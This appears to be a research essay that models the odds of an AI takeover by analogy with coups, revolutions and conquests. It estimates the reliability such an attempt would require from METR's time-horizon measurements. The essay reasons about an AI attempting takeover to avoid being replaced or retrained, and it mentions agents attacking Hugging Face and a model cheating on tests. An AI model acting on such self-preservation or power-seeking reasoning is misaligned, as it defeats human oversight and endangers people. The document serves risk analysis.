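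A government's defences might also fail together. *AI-enabled coups* warns that if one developer's AI designs most military systems, the same few flaws could appear in nearly all of them. A government could then believe it had several independent defences when it had only one. Saddam Hussein had a similar problem when he expanded his Republican Guard so much that he needed another guard to protect him from it.

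Of the recorded causes of coup failure, the strength of the defenders seems the most likely to apply fully to an AI, and the defenders might well be stronger than in a coup. The main exception would be a world where people had already handed most of their defences to AI.

### Whether fence-sitters would join an AI

Successful plotters usually control a small part of the army when they start. They win because the rest of the army joins them or doesn't resist, and they then take over a working state. Clerks keep collecting taxes, police officers keep directing traffic, and the army takes orders from a new commander. The officers who join expect to keep their jobs, and perhaps to get better ones.

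An officer would have less to gain from backing an AI than from backing a general. In the global game, a coup can topple regimes with a strength of up to 0.5 when officers have as much to gain from joining a winner as to lose from joining a loser. If officers gain only a quarter as much from joining a winning AI, that limit falls to 0.2. The AI would then fail against regimes with strengths between 0.2 and 0.5, which a general could topple.

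In the game of the major and the colonel, the result can be starker still. When a split cost each officer 18, the major was ready to join if he was 51% sure that the colonel would. Suppose that he expects life under an AI to be so bad that he now gets −9 instead of 1:

| Major's payoff if both back the plotters | How sure he must be that the colonel will join |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| −9 | 69% |
| −18 | 100% |

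Below −18, he would rather fight his friend than serve the AI, and no broadcast or show of strength can change his mind.

The AI would also struggle to make promises that officers believed, as human plotters do with a ruler's guards. *AI-enabled coups* points out that human leaders with AI workforces could replace even their closest allies once they had won. Officers could foresee that an AI able to build and run its own machines might not need soldiers after taking power, whereas a human dictator usually does.

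Officers might well back an AI despite these reasons to refuse. People have served rulers they feared and hated when they thought everyone else would obey. *AI-enabled coups* notes that many coups succeed because they seem inevitable, and an AI that controlled an army's communications could make itself look stronger than it was. The officers might also not know they were backing an AI. If a general or a president appeared to be in charge, they would weigh his offer as they would in any coup, and would not consider their reasons to refuse an AI until later.

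An AI acting openly would probably win over far fewer people than a general would, but one acting through a human leader might win over nearly as many. The second case is close to an AI-enabled coup, for which the historical success rate of coups is a better guide.

Anyone who sorts the failures by cause therefore also has to ask which successes depended on help that an AI would not get. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, plotters who made no mistakes could have succeeded in up to 90 of 100 attempts. But if 60 of those 90 would have succeeded only because undecided officers joined them, and those officers would have refused to join an AI, an error-free AI would succeed in at most 30.

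The bar for success is also lower for a coup than for an AI takeover. A coup is recorded as a success if the new ruler holds power for seven days, and the ruler needs to control only one country. An AI would have to keep control for much longer, and against other countries too, so its chance of succeeding would have to be lower than its chance of surviving the first week.

### Other reference classes

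If coups are a poor comparison for an AI takeover, self-coups might be a better one. They are the closest match for an AI that already runs much of a government, because the ruler in a self-coup starts with that control and needs others only to acquiesce. But a president who suspends the constitution still holds the office that soldiers and officials are used to obeying. An AI would have to rely entirely on people's dependence on it, and few rulers have tested whether that is enough.

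Revolutions resemble an AI takeover in a different respect, because revolutionaries usually start outside the state and command no army. They make up for this with numbers. The young people who brought down Nepal's government in 2025 succeeded because so many people joined them on the streets and the army stayed out of the way. An AI could run a very large number of copies, but soldiers who hesitate to fire on their neighbours would not have the same reason to hesitate to destroy servers. Revolutions are therefore weak evidence about AI takeover unless an AI could persuade large numbers of people to support it.

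Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI, proposed a third comparison in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, and Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important Indian Ocean ports for Portugal. None of them held a position in the society he attacked. Kokotajlo argues that they won with modest advantages in technology and experience, so an AI might not need an overwhelming lead over humanity either.

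Conquest is the best of the three comparisons for an AI that has better technology than its opponents but no authority over them. It also answers the objection that nobody would follow an alien power. Thousands of Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés because they hated the Aztecs more than they feared him. But that makes conquest look rather like a coup, because local people decided the outcome by choosing a side. Disease weakened the Aztecs and the Incas, though it does not explain Albuquerque's victories. The conquerors could also expect reinforcements from home, which an AI on Earth could not.

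The essay's three men are also famous because they won. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and Pánfilo de Narváez led roughly 300 Spaniards into Florida in 1528, of whom only four survived. To get a success rate, someone would have to list all the small expeditions that attacked large societies, including those that vanished without a record. That would be harder than listing coups, which newspapers have reported on since 1945, because nobody kept count of expeditions in the sixteenth century.

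## Working out how reliable an AI would have to be

Human plotters make mistakes and still win about half the time, so an AI would not need perfect execution to seize power. How reliable it would have to be depends on its chances of winning if it carries out the plan well and if it doesn't.

### A formula for reliability

Let r be the probability that plotters avoid a decisive execution error, meaning a mistake bad enough to wreck the plan. Let s be their chance of winning when execution is sound, and u their chance when they botch it. Their overall chance of success, p, is then

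p = r·s + (1 − r)·u

which rearranges to

r = (p − u)/(s − u)

Only r measures reliability. Both s and u depend on the plotters' position, the strength of the defenders and whether fence-sitters join the plot, so even flawless plotters may have a low s.

For the average coup, p is 50%. If plotters win 70% of the time when they execute a coup soundly and 10% of the time when they botch it, the formula gives r = 0.4/0.6, or 67%. Out of 300 such attempts, the plotters would execute 200 soundly and win 140 of them. They would botch the other 100 and win ten.

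The 70% is an assumption, but researchers could replace it with an estimate if they judged why enough coups failed. If better execution would have reversed a share m of all failures, flawless plotters would win p + m(1 − p) of the time. With p at 50%, an m of 40% gives 70%. The rough judgements of m for Spain, Venezuela and Benin averaged 33%, which would give 67%. Estimating u would be harder, because researchers would also have to find the serious errors in successful coups.

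We can't work out r, the chance of avoiding decisive errors, from success rates alone. Coups by elite officers succeed 76% of the time and coups by combat officers 29%. Suppose both groups avoid decisive errors two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that elite officers succeed 90% of the time when they avoid such errors (s) and 48% when they don't (u), while combat officers succeed 40% and 7% of the time. These figures produce both success rates even though the two groups are equally reliable.

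### How position can replace reliability

The same formula shows what an AI would need. The inputs below are illustrative, and the AI in each case wants a 90% chance of success:

| Plotters | Target (p) | Sound execution wins (s) | Botched execution wins (u) | Reliability needed (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in an average coup | 50% | 70% | 10% | 67% |
| AI with little margin for error | 90% | 95% | 10% | 94% |
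| AI in a stronger position | 90% | 99% | 60% | 77% |
| AI facing better defences | 90% | 85% | 10% | Impossible |

The AI with little margin for error can tolerate a decisive mistake about once in 17 attempts. The AI in the stronger position can tolerate one nearly once in four attempts, because it usually wins anyway. A stronger position can therefore make up for lower reliability. A chief of staff can send a second order if the first goes astray, but a captain may not get the chance.

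Against the better defences, the formula gives a required reliability of 107%, which is impossible. Even an AI that never made a mistake would win only 85% of the time and miss its target. An s of about 85% could easily arise if sound execution gave a 95% chance of taking control and a 90% chance at the harder task of keeping it.

At the other extreme, if u were 90%, an AI could botch its plan every time and still reach its target. People would have to have handed over so much control that almost no mistake could stop the AI from succeeding.

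### What sets the target

Plotters who would lose nine times as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one need a 90% chance of success for an attempt to be worth the risk. An AI's threshold would also depend on how much it would lose from failure and gain from success, so it need not be 90%.

An AI's gain from a takeover is the difference between what it could get by seizing power and what people would let it have anyway. An AI with modest aims that people were already helping it pursue would gain little, so it would need a high chance of success to justify an attempt. An AI that failed would probably be shut down or retrained, which is a small loss for a system that expects to be replaced soon anyway.

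Developers often replace their models within months, which makes waiting dangerous for an AI whose successor might have different goals. Let w be the chance that waiting leads to a loss as bad as failure. With the same nine-to-one ratio, and with s at 95% and u at 10%, the requirements fall quickly:

| Danger of waiting (w) | Launch threshold (p) | Reliability needed (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 94% |
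| 25% | 67.5% | 68% |
| 50% | 45% | 41% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 9% | None |

In the last row, even a botched attempt has a 10% chance of success, which is above the threshold, so an AI in that situation would have reason to act however unreliable it was.

Better prospects later are a reason to wait. If being replaced is as bad for an AI as a failed takeover, an AI with a 50% chance of success today that expects a 90% chance next year should wait unless its chance of being replaced before then is above 44%. If it expected its successors to share its goals, it would lose little by being replaced and could be very patient.

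All this assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misunderstood the scorer they were trying to beat, and a system equally mistaken about an army might act when its real chance of success was far below its threshold. People also have reason to worry long before an AI's chance of success reaches 90%, because even a 10% chance of losing control of a country is very large.

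### What human error implies for an AI

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the fact that half of coups succeed.

One view is that an AI's unreliability offers little protection against a takeover. Coup plotters panic, lose touch with each other and forget to pack half their explosives, yet about half of them win. The figures for the average coup imply that plotters who botched five plans out of six would still win 20% of the time. Anyone who counts on an AI's mistakes to prevent a takeover has to explain why mistakes would hurt an AI more than they hurt human plotters.

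One explanation is that the colonels had help from fence-sitters, who might refuse to join an AI. An AI's u could be close to zero, while the colonels' was 10% or more. The argument is therefore good evidence against the claim that an AI would need near-perfect execution in every situation, but weak evidence that a blundering AI would do as well as blundering officers.

A second view is that the 50% overstates an AI's chances, since it comes from insiders who chose when to act. If an AI had the assumed s of a combat officer, 40%, even perfect reliability would not raise its chance of success to 50%. This view is convincing for an AI that has only access to a company's computers. It becomes less convincing as people give AI systems more authority, and an AI that nobody was about to replace could choose when to act as carefully as any general.

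The third view is that coups and AI takeovers differ too much for any of these numbers to mean anything. Its supporters are right that nobody can read an AI's s or u off a list of coups, and that readers can mistake a made-up 95% for a measurement once it is in a table. But they also have to give up the claim that an AI would need to be 99.9% reliable, which is a numerical estimate too. The formula is still useful without good inputs, because it shows what a person must believe about s and u to hold a given opinion about r, though not which opinion is correct.

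### Measured reliability on long tasks

The most widely cited measurements of AI reliability come from METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt the tasks to establish how long each one takes. An AI agent then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

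The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, an AI given a 50% chance of executing a plan might always succeed at that particular plan or always fail.

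METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes.

Horizons have since grown much longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The intervals are wide partly because only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests.

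METR published a new version of its chart, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

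The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

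### Ord's constant failure rate

For a target like 94%, we need to know time horizons at reliability levels well above 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, so we have to extrapolate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to do it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, so doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate q is

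T = T₅₀ × ln(q)/ln(0.5)

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Adding another nine to the required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

Ord thought the pattern might arise because a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the task. That would mean agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

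In February 2026, Ord gave up his assumption that an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve in which the rate can rise or fall as the task goes on, and found that it fell for every model. Ord accepts this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. It means that agents do better on very long tasks than his earlier model predicted, and worse on very short ones. He also points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own type of curve does, and that there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

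The choice of curve matters a great deal for takeover. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The longest task it could complete at each level of reliability would be:

| Reliability needed | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 23 hours | 20 hours | 16 hours |
| 77% | 15 hours | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| 94% | 3.6 hours | 2.6 hours | 43 minutes |
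| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |

The middle column assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the last column uses Hamilton's typical value of 0.6 for the Weibull curve's shape parameter. The estimates are close at 67% but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%.

The three estimates differ even more for long plans. A plan that would take a skilled person six months of full-time work, about 1,000 hours, would have a one in 34 million chance of being executed soundly under the constant rate, 0.8% under the falling rate and 4% under METR's type of curve.

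If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the failure rate were constant, the same AI developer's models would reach 77% on a 1,000-hour plan in about 22 months and 94% in about 29. The stronger position in the earlier table would then be equivalent to seven or eight months of progress, or about a year with the falling failure rate. These are not forecasts of a takeover, because nobody knows how many hours of human work a takeover would correspond to.

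Even Ord's revision may be mistaken. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we can't tell from METR's curve whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours. About 27% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 20% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, because half of the attempts at the harder tasks have already failed. The failure rate seems to fall, though it is constant within every task.

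Zhao compares how often one run of a task succeeds with how often two runs both do, which separates differences between tasks from changes in the error rate during a task. For five leading models on METR's original task suite, this method gives evidence against a constant or falling error rate, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained its figures for how long humans take. An AI that had carried out most of a plan might therefore be at least as prone to error in the last stretch as at the beginning.

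### Reliability in real work

Tasks in METR's suite come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Work inside AI companies is less clearly specified and harder to check, and AI agents do worse at it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

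If we assume that the two groups of tasks take three and six hours and that the failure rate is constant, OpenAI's October figures imply half-lives of about 2.7 and 4 hours, at most a tenth of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a larger gap at the 80% level. It puts the 80% horizon at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, but for real work at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google.

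Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth as long. Researchers may also give agents work that is unusually hard or badly described, though Naam tried to allow for this. Even so, his figures are a better guide than METR's to how agents perform when nobody has prepared the task for them.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging which colonel will waver is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, because there is no automatic way to check the answer beforehand.

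### Why a test score is not r

Even a perfect measurement of success on long tasks would not give r for a takeover, mainly because the tasks in METR's suite, as Ord notes, involve no interaction with other agents. A program with a bug stays the same while the agent looks for it, but a government that notices something odd may change its passwords, move its troops or shut down the system. An agent that recovers from nine errors out of ten when it has unlimited tries might recover from far fewer when each error warns an opponent.

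Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the AI has a 5% chance of making an error at each. If it can repair 90% of its errors, it has a 90% chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors. If opponents react so quickly that it can repair only half, that chance falls to 60%, even though the AI is just as skilled at each step.

Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate at later steps in some models, while a model that reasoned before acting stayed fairly stable. Prompting a model to reconsider can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

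Other differences make the scores too low as estimates of r. A model that leaves one requirement of a coding task unmet usually fails the test, but a coup can succeed despite many failed subtasks, and r covers only the decisive ones. Developers also test agents one at a time, while in a takeover several copies could check one another's work, which would help if they didn't all make the same mistake. If three copies each had an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

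We therefore can't convert a 50% horizon of a working week into a value for r. The measurements do suggest that current agents are still far from reliable on long, messy work but are improving quickly.

### Which input matters most

Starting from the AI with little margin for error, which needs 94%, we can change one input at a time:

| Input | Low, starting and high values | Reliability needed |
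|---|---|---|
| Target (p) | 50%, 90%, 95% | 47%, 94%, 100% |
| Sound execution wins (s) | 90%, 95%, 99% | 100%, 94%, 90% |
| Botched execution wins (u) | 0%, 10%, 60% | 95%, 94%, 86% |

The target has the largest effect on the required reliability. It depends on what the AI wants and fears, which nobody can observe directly. In the table on the danger of waiting, changing the target lowered the required reliability from 94% to zero. An estimate of how reliable an AI must be before it would attempt a takeover is therefore mostly an estimate of its motives.

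Calculating the chance that an attempt would succeed requires no target, because p is the result. If r is 94%, a ten-point fall in s lowers p by 9.4 points, the same fall in r lowers it by 8.5, and the same fall in u lowers it by only 0.6. If r is 50%, a ten-point fall in r still lowers p by 8.5 points, but the same fall in s or u lowers it by five. Point for point, reliability and position therefore matter about equally to an AI that rarely blunders, while reliability matters more to one that often does.

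But we are much less certain about s than about r. With s at 95% and u at 10%, raising r from 50% to 94% raises the chance of success from 52% to 90%. With r at 94% and u still at 10%, raising s from 5% to 95% raises the chance from about 5% to 90%. Both values of s are plausible, depending on how much control people have already given the AI, so the AI's position matters most to the outcome.

The most alarmed forecasts assume a high s. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who expects that if AI systems begin improving themselves in a rapid feedback loop, the resulting systems could very easily overpower humanity in a conflict. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. The article also reports that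 most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away, and that many of the premises are hotly contested.

If Cotra is right about the systems at the end of that loop, both s and u would be high, and an AI could win despite serious blunders. But if she is wrong and people can still cut such systems off, s could stay low even for an AI that never made a mistake.
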